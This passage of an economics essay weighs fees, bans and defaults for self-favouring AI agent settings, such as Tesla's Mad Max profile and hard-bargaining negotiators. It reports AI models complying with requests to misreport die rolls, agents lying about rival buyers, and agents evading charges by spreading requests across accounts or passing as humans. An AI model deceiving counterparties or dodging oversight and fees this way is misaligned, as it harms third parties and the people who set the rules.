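Neither company mentions driving profiles when it describes its discount, and no insurer appears to charge different rates for them. If none does, a Lemonade customer pays the same half price for a mile in Mad Max as for a mile in the gentlest profile. Suppose the software normally halves the risk of a crash, and Mad Max doubles that reduced risk. The car would then be as risky as one driven by a person, but the owner would still get 50% off.

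The discount also depends on Tesla's own data, which Lemonade says shows that miles driven by the software are twice as safe as those driven manually. ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* reports that neither company paid the other as part of the agreement, so Lemonade stands to lose money if the figures are wrong. They may well be wrong, as Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's safety statistics "misleading and incomplete" in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation.

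### Paying for the harm afterwards

Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, so it works like a corrective charge paid afterwards. Suppose an assertive profile adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a crash that does $50,000 of harm to other people. A user who is liable for that harm would pay an extra $50 a year on average, and will choose the profile only if it is worth more than that to them. No authority has to inspect the setting or estimate the harm in advance.

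American car insurance mostly works differently. In all the states that Jin and Vasserman studied, drivers are liable only if they are at least partly at fault. If a car pulls into a tight but legal gap and two cars behind it collide, the first car's user may owe nothing.

Even strict liability can work poorly for agents, because victims may be unlikely to sue and the people who cause harm may be unable to pay for it. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that rules set in advance may do better than liability when either problem is present.

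Victims won't sue over small losses. If an assertive car delays 30 drivers by 4 seconds each, and an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, each driver loses about 2 cents. The total is 67 cents, which would justify a charge, but no driver would spend a minute claiming 2 cents. The same is true of the booking site's customers, who each wait a fraction of a second longer.

Larger losses are worth suing over, but it can be hard to prove who or what caused them. After one of its cars killed a teacher, Tesla confirmed from its own data that driver assistance was on, and it also holds the video of the crash (Lambert (2026), *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*). Redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about such cases (Hill and Parkinson (2026), *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

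Investigators can sometimes separate the driver's actions from the software's. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a case in which they found that the driver had overridden the car. But federal investigators do this work for deaths, not for a scratched bumper or a lost sale.

Courts could in principle make up for the victims who never sue. If only one victim in 20 can trace the harm to its cause, the court could multiply damages by 20, so that users on average pay for all the harm they cause. Someone found liable for $5,000 of damage would then owe $100,000, which many people don't have.

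Many users couldn't pay for the harm they cause. The states in Jin and Vasserman's study require drivers to have liability cover of only $25,000 to $100,000. If a crash does $2 million of harm and the user has $100,000 of cover and $50,000 in savings, the victims get at most $150,000. If a setting adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such a crash, the right charge is $200 a year, but the user and insurer together can expect to pay only $15.

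Liability can also be slow. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla quietly settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash, so no court ruled on how much of the harm the software had caused.

Insurance premiums respond to harm sooner than that, but claims are too rare to show quickly how risky a particular driver is. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data made about one liability claim every ten years. If a profile raised that rate by 20%, the driver would make one about every eight years, and an insurer would need decades to notice the change from that driver's claims alone. But if 10,000 similar drivers used each profile, the insurer could expect about 1,200 claims a year from the riskier group and 1,000 from the other, which is a clear difference. Insurers could therefore work out a fair premium for Mad Max within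 a year or so, if carmakers told them who used it and the insurers adjusted for differences between the people who choose it and those who don't.

### Ways around the charge

Written instructions can easily replace a setting. Suppose a negotiating app charges $1 for its "hard bargaining" option. A user could leave it off and type "My limit is $8,000, and I'll walk away if they want more." The company can't tell whether this is a bluff or the truth.

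The company could have an AI model read the instructions and decide who should pay. Suppose users start a million negotiations a day, 5% of them with instructions that warrant the charge, and the model classifies 95% of instructions correctly. The company would then charge correctly for 47,500 negotiations a day and wrongly for another 47,500. The model would also have to read what users tell their agents about how much they can afford and how badly they need the deal.

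A charge on instructions could also lead users to pay for a stronger model instead, which would leave counterparties no better off. In Project Deal, using a stronger model affected prices more than giving aggressive instructions did.

Some users could avoid the company by running an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. No company would then see their instructions or add a charge. The heaviest users would gain the most. If the charge is 10 cents a negotiation and running a model privately costs an extra $40 a month, a household that negotiates 20 times a month will stay and pay $2. A reseller that negotiates 5,000 times will save $460 by leaving, so the charge would fall on people who do little harm.

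A charge on behaviour is harder to escape this way, because a privately run agent still has to visit the website. But if the site charges only agents, their users have a reason to make them pass as people, and each new way of detecting agents soon leads to a new way of avoiding detection. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites used to recognise automated visitors by their internet addresses, browser details and speed of requests. Agents can now work through a browser in which the user is already logged in, and imitate human mouse movements and scrolling.

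A website that charges people and agents the same price for each request doesn't need to tell them apart. A person who opens ten pages at 0.2 cents each would owe 2 cents, and an agent that opens 400 would owe 80 cents.

Many websites would rather give everyone a free allowance, but users could then get more by opening extra accounts, as they could with free permits. Users can also escape a bad record by opening a new account, so a charge that rises after complaints would work only if the site could link each person's accounts.

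A carmaker controls the car's software and can reliably record which driving profile is selected. But an owner could leave the car on its gentlest profile to save on the premium and still press the accelerator when in a hurry.

People may not have to look for these tricks themselves, because telling an agent to "keep my costs down" gives it a reason to find the cheapest wording, spread its requests over several accounts or pass as a person. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that developers should train agents in a duty of loyalty like the one human agents owe their principals. This would protect users from agents that secretly serve someone else, but a loyal agent might also be better at avoiding charges, unless its training rules this out.

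### Knowing whose agent it is

Agent identification would solve some of these problems. Pattison and colleagues want agents to tell a website who they are, their purpose and who authorised them. The site could then bill the right person, add up the requests from all of that person's accounts, and trace damage to someone who can pay for it.

Identification helps most where the law already holds a principal responsible for what an agent does. Desai and Riedl mention the case of Air Canada, which was liable when its customer service chatbot offered a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to honour. Everyone knew whose chatbot it was, but a seller who deals with an anonymous shopping agent may have nobody to hold to account.

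Knowing whom an agent acts for does not reveal its instructions. The developer could attach a signed statement of the agent's setting, but this would be only as reliable as the developer, and it would omit anything the user had asked for without using the setting. A negotiator would also hesitate to show the other side such a statement, because revealing a willingness to settle quickly would weaken the negotiator's position.

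Websites could make identification voluntary and rely on considerate users to identify their agents. Suppose three users' agents cost other people $2, $6 and $10 a month, and a site that can't tell them apart charges each user $6. The $2 user identifies the agent to pay $2 instead. The average for the other two is now $8, so the site raises their charge to $8, and the $6 user also identifies the agent. Only the $10 user stays anonymous and is charged $10, so all three users pay what their agents cost other people.

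This fails if people value their privacy. If each user would pay $3 to stay anonymous, the $2 user still comes forward, because $2 plus the $3 loss of privacy is less than $6. But the $6 user stays hidden, because $6 plus $3 is more than $8. The $10 user then stays hidden too and pays $2 too little. Jin and Vasserman found something similar among drivers. Most stayed out of the monitoring programme because they disliked it, and the insurer could not charge them much more because they could easily buy cheap cover from its competitors.

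Desai and Riedl point to a simpler control, the application programming interface (API) that a website provides for other software. Agents often use a site through its API. The site decides which requests the API accepts, so it can limit or charge for them without knowing the user's instructions. If the API is too expensive, an agent can still try the ordinary web pages, so the site has to charge for those too.

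### Who should collect the money?

The developer can collect a charge on settings most cheaply because it already runs the menu and bills the user, but it has the least reason to do it well. Tesla promoted its Mad Max profile as a selling point, and a company that loses customers by charging for such a profile will want a low charge. If the developer keeps the money, it will set the charge that earns it the most, regardless of the harm. If it has to pass the money on, it gains by underreporting how many users choose the profile.

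Selling a choice of settings may also help a developer avoid liability. Contissa and colleagues note that an ethical knob would shift responsibility for the car's moral choices from the manufacturer to the user, which could make such cars easier to bring to market. A manufacturer that had to pay for part of the harm would have more reason to leave out the worst settings.

Platforms and websites are more eager to charge for requests, because they bear some of the cost themselves. But a site that users can't do without will charge too much, like the monopolist in the queue example.

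Insurers have a better incentive than either, at least for crashes. They lose money on claims if they charge too little for a risky profile, and lose customers to rivals if they charge too much. But they have no reason to charge for delay, noise or fright, because nobody makes a claim for them, or for the part of a loss above the policy limit. They also tend to keep what they learn to themselves. Jin and Vasserman's model suggests that if the law made insurers share their monitoring data with competitors, they would offer smaller discounts for joining, and fewer drivers would agree to monitoring.

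Insurers also have no reason to charge for hard bargaining, because no insurer covers sellers who lose a deal when the buyer's agent bargains too hard.

The state is the only collector that can charge on behalf of bystanders and require companies to hand over data. But it has less information than any other collector, and it can come to depend on the revenue, which might make it reluctant to see agents become more considerate.

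For cars, the state could leave collection to insurers and correct their pricing errors. It could require carmakers to report the driving profile with the mileage and with every crash, so that insurers could price each profile. It could also raise the minimum compulsory cover. If that rose from $100,000 to $10 million, the insurer's expected cost for the egoistic setting in the earlier example would rise from 10 cents to $10 a year, the full value of the harm. The state would still need a separate charge, such as a toll, for delays that never lead to a claim.

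## When a price is the wrong instrument

Even a correctly set and honestly collected charge may do harm. Some users avoid self-favouring settings because they think it would be wrong to gain at other people's expense. Once they can pay for such a setting, it may seem like any other purchase, and they may stop avoiding it. Some settings may also be wrong to sell at any price.

### A fine for late parents

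The best-known evidence for the first worry comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 pm, and a teacher had to stay with any children whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than 10 minutes late, and dropped it twelve weeks later without explanation.

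| Late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled the number of late arrivals, and removing it didn't bring the number back down.

Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness that they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or, because the contract did not mention lateness, parents who were often late may have feared losing their child's place, and then inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. If the second explanation is right, a website could avoid the problem by making clear that it will still block the worst offenders, whatever they pay.

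The extra lateness was not necessarily wasteful. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so 10 shekels would usually have paid someone to wait. But the money went to the centre's owner, not to the teachers who stayed late.

Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. When a French city later fined late parents, lateness fell, whereas it had risen in Haifa. The French fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city also explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, and it could exclude a child as a last resort.

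### When payment weakens a moral motive

When payment displaces a moral motive, economists call it "crowding out". In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the offer included yearly compensation. Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar effect when they asked people to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those offered an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra.

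Payments can also work as economists expect, or even strengthen a moral motive. Ireland introduced a charge of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags in 2002, along with a publicity campaign about litter, and bag use fell by more than 90%. The charge was popular, and taking a plastic bag came to seem antisocial. In a 2012 review of 50 experiments, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes concluded that an incentive's effect depends largely on the message people take from it. It can backfire if they read it as distrust, or as a sign that self-interest is acceptable.

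A charge on a setting would have to allow for any guilt users already feel. Suppose a setting does $4 of harm to other people, and users' gains from it are spread evenly between $0 and $10. If guilt deters each user as much as a $3 charge would, only those who gain more than $3 choose the setting. The table gives the share of users who choose it and the net gain per user, which is users' gains minus the harm.

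| Charge | If users feel guilty | If users feel no guilt |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 70%, $1.75 | 100%, $1.00 |
| **$1** | 60%, $1.80 | 90%, $1.35 |
| **$4** | 30%, $1.35 | 60%, $1.80 |

The usual corrective charge of $4 is right only if users feel no guilt. If they still feel guilty when charged, $4 deters too many people, and the right charge is $1. But a $1 charge that removes the guilt is worse than no charge. Since guilt alone achieves 97% of the greatest possible gain, an authority that can't predict how users will react may do best to leave this setting free. A short trial is also risky, because if the guilt does not return when the charge ends, as may have happened in Haifa, everyone will use the setting.

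How much this matters depends on the setting. Few people feel guilty when their agent opens 400 web pages, because they never see the load it puts on the site, so a fee per request would remove little guilt. A fee for hard bargaining would remove much more from a user who would otherwise never bully a private seller.

### A loose goal makes cheating easier

Handing a task to a machine can weaken moral motives before anyone introduces a charge. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. People earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on, which meant they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. About 1,400 people took part in the first two experiments.

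About 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest. The share fell to 75% when people had to give the machine an explicit rule for each number, such as "if I roll a two, report a six". It fell to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were much the same.

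The dial is very similar to a self-favouring setting. Köbis and colleagues think the dial encourages cheating because users can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie, and so avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. A charge could give them another excuse, since they would have bought the setting from a reputable company.

The researchers also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. Many human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with such requests 98% of the time when no warning was added, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. These models are all old, but the result shows that replacing a human agent with an AI can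 remove the check of the agent's conscience, which might stop a salesman from lying when his firm tells him to.

### Deciding in advance can make people kinder

Celso de Melo and his colleagues found the opposite effect in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*. In their main experiments, people faced choices such as whether to run a car's air conditioning, which made their trip more comfortable but polluted the air for everyone. Those who programmed a driverless car in advance chose more cooperatively than those who acted as if they were driving. The researchers concluded that programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent to people. They had expected delegation to make people more selfish, according to USC ICT's *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*.

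The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. People who programmed the car decided in advance and knew exactly what it would do, while people who set the profit dial could leave the unpleasant details to the machine. Within the die-roll experiments, too, people were more honest when they had to state exactly what the machine should report.

That can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who gave explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. The type of wrong may matter too. A false die roll takes a few cents from a researcher's budget, whereas running the air conditioning makes things worse for the other players.

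Both findings suggest that a negotiating app should ask users about specific tactics instead of offering a slider marked "maximise my gain". The slider makes it easy for users to ignore how the agent will get that gain. A question such as "May the agent invent a rival buyer to raise the price?" makes them decide in advance and in plain terms. Replacing the slider with such questions might prevent more harm than charging for it, and would cost almost nothing.

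### Permissions that should not be for sale

Some philosophers object to selling certain permissions even if the price reduces the harm. In 1994, Robert Goodin compared environmental taxes with the medieval Church's sale of indulgences, which people bought to reduce the punishment for their sins. He argued that a government may be selling something it has no right to sell, and that payment can make a wrong seem acceptable.

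Michael Sandel made a related argument about tradable pollution permits in 1997. He argued that a fine expresses disapproval, while a fee is merely a price. A rich hiker who drops a beer can into the Grand Canyon and regards the fine as the cost of convenience has misunderstood what the fine is for. Sandel also feared that countries able to buy their way out of cutting emissions would lose the sense of shared sacrifice.

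Economists usually reply that charging for something doesn't imply approving of it. Governments tax cigarettes without recommending them, and a company that pollutes for free already has permission to do so, on better terms than a company that pays. Most pollution also comes from activities that are useful in moderation, such as heating a house. On this view, the amount of harm that remains matters most, and a charge leaves less than doing nothing does.

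The reply is convincing for a slow queue, where users' requests slightly delay one another. Joining the queue wrongs nobody, so charging for it does not make a wrong seem acceptable. The price only discourages requests worth less than the delay they cause. Goodin's question of who owns the thing for sale still applies, but the site could answer it by returning the money to the people who wait.

A fee is the wrong instrument for deceptive negotiation. Suppose an agent selling a car falsely says that another buyer has offered $9,000. Any extra money the seller gets comes from the buyer, so the lie creates no overall gain to offset the deals it ruins. The buyer also can't protect themselves by refusing a bad deal, because the lie hides how bad it is. Lying harms honest sellers too. Buyers have good reason to take claims about rival offers seriously when nine in ten are true, but if a fee makes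 lying normal and only half are true, a seller with a real offer will struggle to convince them.

The right number of such lies is close to zero, and a charge high enough to achieve that is effectively a ban. A ban probably wouldn't reduce users' payouts much, because Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout. But it should leave room for normal haggling. American lawyers' professional rules forbid false statements of important facts, but generally don't treat a statement about the price a client would accept as a statement of fact. That standard would generally allow an agent to say "I can't go above $8,000" even if it could, but not to invent a rival offer.

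Risks of death are harder to judge because people already trade them against money and time. Every car trip puts pedestrians at some risk, and a society that refused to allow any such risk would have to ban cars. A charge for the small extra risk of driving faster within the speed limit seems no worse than an insurance premium. But a setting that tells a car to kill a pedestrian to save its passenger, like the egoistic end of the ethical knob, is hard to defend in the same way. The pedestrian hasn't agreed to this and cannot receive compensation afterwards. Even if the economists' arithmetic is correct on average, as it may be, the charge would still let one person buy priority over another's life.

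### A ban, a default or one setting for everybody

A ban suits conduct that is nearly always harmful. When the conduct is sometimes worthwhile, a ban also prevents the good uses. In the earlier example of pushy merges, a 5-cent charge still allows merges worth 6.7 cents to the passenger, for a net gain of 1.7 cents each, while a ban prevents them all. If recording and billing a merge costs more than 1.7 cents, the ban is better than the charge.

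A milder alternative is a considerate default, where the agent treats other people well unless its user says otherwise. Defaults can have large effects because many people never change them. In a trial with almost 42,000 German households, making green electricity the default raised the share who bought it nearly tenfold. A default also preserves users' guilt about choosing the selfish option, since it isn't for sale and they have to ask for it. But a default does little to stop people who gain a lot from the selfish option, and they may do most of the harm.

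Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 for the third alternative, one compulsory ethics setting in every driverless car. If passengers could choose, they said, each would pick a car that protected its own passengers, and everyone would be less safe. They favoured a setting that minimises total harm.

Suppose that in a rare kind of crash, a car must kill either its one passenger or two people outside. Each year, every person has a 1 in a million chance of being the passenger and a 2 in a million chance of being one of the two people outside.

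| Your yearly risk of death, per million | Other cars protect their passengers | Other cars minimise deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car protects you** | 2 | 0 |
| **Your car minimises deaths** | 3 | 1 |

Whatever others do, you lower your own risk by choosing the car that protects you. If everyone does so, each person's risk is 2 in a million, when it could be 1 in a million. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the $40 negotiation. A charge could also solve this one, but somebody would have to put a money value on a life, and a person who valued their own life very highly could still pay for the car that protects them. A compulsory setting solves the dilemma for everyone.

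Gogoll and Müller's argument works best if people share the risks roughly equally. Someone who travels everywhere by car gains from the protective setting even if everybody has it. A rule against the setting may still be fair to that person, but it isn't in their own interest.

Another difficulty is that people want the rule for others more than for themselves. In six American surveys with 1,928 participants, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) found that most people thought a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. They wanted other people to buy such cars, but for themselves they preferred a car that would protect its passengers even if more pedestrians died. Participants also rated how likely they were to buy a driverless car, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median rating fell from 59 to 21 if the government required cars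 to minimise deaths.

Answers about imaginary cars may not predict what people buy. But even a much smaller effect could matter if driverless cars are safer overall. Suppose replacing a million ordinary cars with driverless ones prevents 50 deaths a year, and the compulsory setting prevents one more. If the rule puts off more than about 2% of buyers, it will lead to more deaths than it prevents.

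### What developers already forbid

AI companies already use bans and defaults to limit what users may have agents do to outsiders. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

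Most of OpenAI's rules for its models are defaults that users and the businesses building on those models can change. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI sets firm limits only where it thinks people need protection. In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI told models to prefer methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible, and prohibited them from deceiving people or acquiring resources unless an instruction with enough authority explicitly allowed it (OpenAI, 2025).

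The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec lets users explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, which nobody could override before. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, regrets the change, but it may make little difference because users could already permit a good deal. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule that models should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. If OpenAI applied this rule to website fees, its agents would not be allowed to avoid them by handing the work to other agents.

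Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent that side's interests. It also lists refusing to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a good professional, and treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. A user can therefore ask Claude to hold out for a better price, but not to invent a rival buyer.

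Written rules do not guarantee good conduct. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the worst record of misconduct in Pan and colleagues' experiment, although Anthropic released it before publishing the constitution.

The wording of a rule also matters. Köbis and colleagues added warnings to requests for full cheating. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well than a message that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", especially when that message came at the end of the user's own instructions. Even the specific message didn't always stop the cheating, and developers who write such prohibitions must foresee each kind of misconduct. Still, a rule such as "Do not claim that another buyer exists unless the user has confirmed it" would probably protect counterparties better than "act with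 integrity".

### Price or prohibition

The legal scholar Robert Cooter proposed a test in 1984. Officials should set a price when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. They should prohibit conduct when they know what people ought to do but can't easily measure the harm of doing otherwise. A website can estimate the delay from one more request without knowing which requests are worthwhile, so it should charge for them. An authority knows that no one should lie about a rival buyer but would struggle to calculate the harm, so it should prohibit such lies.

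When Cooter's test gives no clear answer for a setting, it helps to ask whether the people harmed could reasonably accept the practice, either because they do the same to others or because money can make up for their loss. It also helps to ask whether users already hold back from using the setting for moral reasons that a charge might weaken.

| Setting | Is some of it worth having? | Can an authority measure the harm? | Best instrument |
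|---|---|---|---|
| **More requests, or a trip on a busy road** | Yes | Yes | Price |
| **Assertive but legal merging** | Yes | Only with a record of each merge | Price if records are cheap, otherwise a considerate default |
| **Firm but honest bargaining** | Yes | Poorly | Considerate default |
| **Lying to a counterparty** | Almost never | Poorly | Ban |
| **Sacrificing others in an unavoidable crash** | No | Only on average | One compulsory setting |

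An activity can need both a price and a rule. Drivers in New York pay to enter the busy part of Manhattan, but paying the toll doesn't entitle them to run a red light there. A website could charge for requests and still forbid agents to use false identities. The penalty for breaking such a rule should rise with each offence and end with the loss of the account, so that nobody mistakes it for the price of a service.

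## Who pays and who gains

Prices suit busy websites and roads, but they favour people with more money. An executive who values an hour at $40 will pay the 5-cent charge for a pushy merge that saves six seconds, and so reach lunch sooner. A cleaner who is late for work but can spare only $20 to save an hour will not pay it, though the cleaner may well need the time more. How much people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need, so their willingness to pay is not a reliable measure of need.

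A charge might limit self-favouring agents to people who can afford them. Whether it would make inequality worse overall depends largely on who gets the money and how poorer people fare when the settings are free.

### Need and the ability to pay

Weitzman, in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity...* (1977), compared two ways of sharing out a fixed supply of something scarce. An authority can sell it at the price that matches demand to supply, or give everyone the same ration. In his model, a person buys x units at price p:

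x = A − Bλp + ε

A is the amount the average person would take for free, and B is how strongly people respond to the price. ε is how far a person's need is above or below the average. λ is how much an extra dollar matters to that person. It averages one and is higher for poorer people, so they cut back more when the price rises. Ideally, each person would get the average share plus ε, which is what they would buy if everyone had the same income.

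Weitzman scored each method by the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal. The price beats the ration by:

δ = V(ε) − B²p²V(λ)

V is the variance, a measure of spread. A ration ignores differences in need, so its error is V(ε). The price's error is the other term, which grows with income inequality and with the price itself.

Suppose a booking site can handle an average of 10 requests per user per day. Half the users need three more than average and half need three fewer. Half are poor (λ = 1.5) and half are rich (λ = 0.5), and need is unrelated to income. If requests were free, users would make 18 a day on average, so the price has to cut the average by 8.

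| Requests a day | Ideal | Equal ration | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor user, great need** | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| **Poor user, little need** | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| **Rich user, great need** | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| **Rich user, little need** | 7 | 10 | 11 |

At the market price, a rich user with little need gets more than a poor user with great need. The formula gives 9 − 64 × 0.25 = −7, so the ration is better. But if free use would average 11 requests instead of 18, the price only has to cut the average by 1. Its error then falls from 16 to 0.25 while the ration's stays at 9, so the price is better.

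When prices are too low for income to matter much, they therefore do well at directing things to the people who need them most. This is probably true of a charge of 0.1 cents a request, but it isn't true of a $100 fee to appeal against the loss of a benefit.

Weitzman meant his test for goods such as medical care and legal aid, whose fair distribution many people value for its own sake. Few people would count hotel searches among them. The test also leaves out the revenue from selling the good, and he warned that what happens to this revenue "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

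### When to depart from the market price

An example shows how much the revenue matters. Suppose a rich user would pay $10 for a site's last priority slot and a poor user would pay $6, and society counts an extra dollar as worth 1 point to the rich user and 2 points to the poor one. An auction would sell the slot to the rich user for about $6.

If the site's owner keeps the $6, and a dollar to the owner counts as 1 point, the auction scores 10 points, with 4 for the rich user and 6 for the owner. A free lottery scores 11, the average of 10 points if the rich user wins and 12 if the poor user does. If the site instead splits the $6 equally between the two users, the auction scores 13.

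*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) gives general conditions for charging less than the market price. A designer who cannot tell who is in need should offer a basic version for free if everyone in a group wants it and a dollar does more good in that group's hands than as revenue. People in the group can still pay for a better version. A tribunal could follow this rule by hearing every appeal for free and charging only for a faster hearing.

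They also find a case for a cheap, rationed option when unwillingness to pay is a strong sign of poverty. But they conclude that market prices are best in many cases, perhaps most, such as when the revenue goes to disadvantaged people or when willingness to pay mainly reflects taste. They also see little reason to give companies a discount, and that reasoning would apply to the AI companies that crawl websites.

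In bargaining, one side may be richer than the other. *Redistribution through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2018) shows that a market's designer may then want buyers to pay more than sellers receive, and to split the difference equally among everyone on the poorer side, whether or not they trade. If buyers pay $50 and sellers receive $44, each sale raises $6 for the poorer side.

Inequality among the sellers can also justify a price above the market level, even though some will then be unable to sell. The sellers most willing to sell tend to be those who most need money, so the higher price helps them. A low price for buyers is less useful, because the poorest people often don't buy. The published version, *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021), accepts price controls when inequality within one side is large and people's behaviour in the market reveals it.

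A levy on every deal could help poorer sellers, but it wouldn't discourage hard bargaining, because gentle bargainers would pay it too. Equal payments to everyone on one side of the market may also attract people who join only to collect them.

### Leaving inequality to the income tax

Many economists would set the charge equal to the harm and use the income tax to address inequality. They rely on a 1976 proof by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz that, under certain conditions, a government with an income tax gains nothing by also taxing or subsidising particular goods.

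*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) shows that these conditions are demanding once people differ in taste as well as earning power. A person's tastes must not affect how much they need an extra dollar or how much society wants to help them, and must be unrelated to how much they can earn. In one of the paper's models, poor people buy less of a good they greatly need so that they can pay for essentials. The best policy in that model subsidises the first units and taxes heavy use, which only people with earnings can afford.

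The fact that a charge takes a larger share of poor people's incomes is not enough reason to lower it. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* (Craig, Lloyd and Moore, 2025) explains that if poor households spend more of their income on fuel only because they have less income, a lower fuel tax helps them no better than a lower income tax would. The lower fuel tax has an advantage only if they need more fuel for some other reason, such as where they live.

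Craig and colleagues separated the two by asking 1,448 Americans how they would spend extra income and comparing the answers with actual spending by richer and poorer households. Income explained nearly all of the difference in spending. A carbon tax equal to the harm would be about 40 cents per dollar spent on household energy and petrol, and concern for inequality lowered the best uniform rate by only 0.2 cents. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI agent use.

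Pai and Strack find, in *Taxing Externalities Without Hurting the Poor*, that a uniform corrective tax is best only if the government gives more weight to richer people. This conflicts with Craig and colleagues less than it appears to, because they let the government adjust the income tax at the same time, whereas Pai and Strack's result also holds when income taxes are already fixed. A city or a website cannot change the income tax, so it has more reason to worry about who bears its charge.

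### Who loses when the settings are free

Even when settings are free, some people will have better agents than others. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish gaps in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They argue that agents could divide people more than earlier technologies did, partly because agents compete directly. A better negotiating agent may get its user more money by taking it from the other side, whereas a better word processor doesn't make anyone else's letters worse.

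The evidence that people with weaker agents lose out is still preliminary. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice. Nobody compensates people for such losses. In the earlier $40 deal, a person with a mild agent can expect $19 against another mild agent but only $9 against a hard one. If most hard agents belong to richer people, a charge that discourages the use of hard agents would reduce inequality, even though the rich can afford it more easily.

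A badly aimed charge could widen the gap between richer and poorer users. If it fell only on instructions such as "negotiate hard", poorer users would pay for a tool they now have free, while the charge would not apply to the stronger models that richer users have.

Agents may also narrow some gaps. Sharp and colleagues mention consumer agents that compare prices and detect deceptive offers, and Pattison and colleagues expect agents to weaken online platforms' power over their users. A fee equal to the harm would preserve much of this benefit. At 0.2 cents a page, a tenant's agent could view 400 flat listings for 80 cents, but a site that set its fee to earn the most money could price the tenant out.

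Some proposals would help the weaker side directly. Pattison and colleagues describe schemes that guarantee everyone a baseline service, or that use credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. Sharp and colleagues suggest "universal basic agency", which would give every citizen access to a reasonably capable agent, though they warn that a single government supplier could weaken competition.

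Giving everyone better agents would not remove the waste from hard bargaining. In the $40 deal, two users with hard agents do equally well, but both do worse than they would if both had mild agents.

### Who pays New York's toll

Before New York's congestion toll began, Lew, Chatterjee and Torres estimated who would pay it in *What Does Congestion Pricing Mean for Outer-Borough New Yorkers in Poverty?*, a study for the Community Service Society, an anti-poverty group that supported the toll. Using census data from 2015 to 2019, they found that 4% of workers living in the four boroughs outside Manhattan travelled to jobs in Manhattan by car or other private vehicle, including taxis. Among workers in poverty, the figure was 2%, or around 5,000 people, while 61% used public transport. Households with a car had a median income of $94,000, compared with $42,000 for those without one.

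Lew and colleagues conclude that more than 50 working people in poverty would gain for each one who paid the toll. They assume that everyone who commutes by public transport benefits when the toll pays for improvements, and they leave out trips other than commutes, such as hospital visits.

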